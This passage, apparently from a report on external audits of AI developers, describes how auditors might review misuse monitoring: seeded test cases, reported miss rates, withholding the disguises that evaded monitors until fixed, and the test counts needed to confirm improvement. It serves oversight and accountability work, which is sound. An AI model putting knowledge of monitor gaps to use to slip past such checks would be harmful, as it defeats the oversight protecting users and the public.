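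Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors in a draft and record its objections. The full report would then go to the developer's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it could not see. A public summary of a monitoring review could give the number of tests, the miss rate and its uncertainty interval for each broad type of misuse. It should leave out the disguises that got past the monitoring, at least until the developer has fixed the problem.

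The developer will want to show that its repairs worked. If it missed 10 of 50 seeded cases in the first round and 5 of 50 in the second, the improvement could easily be luck. The reviewer would need about 200 tests in each round to have a good chance of confirming a real fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%.
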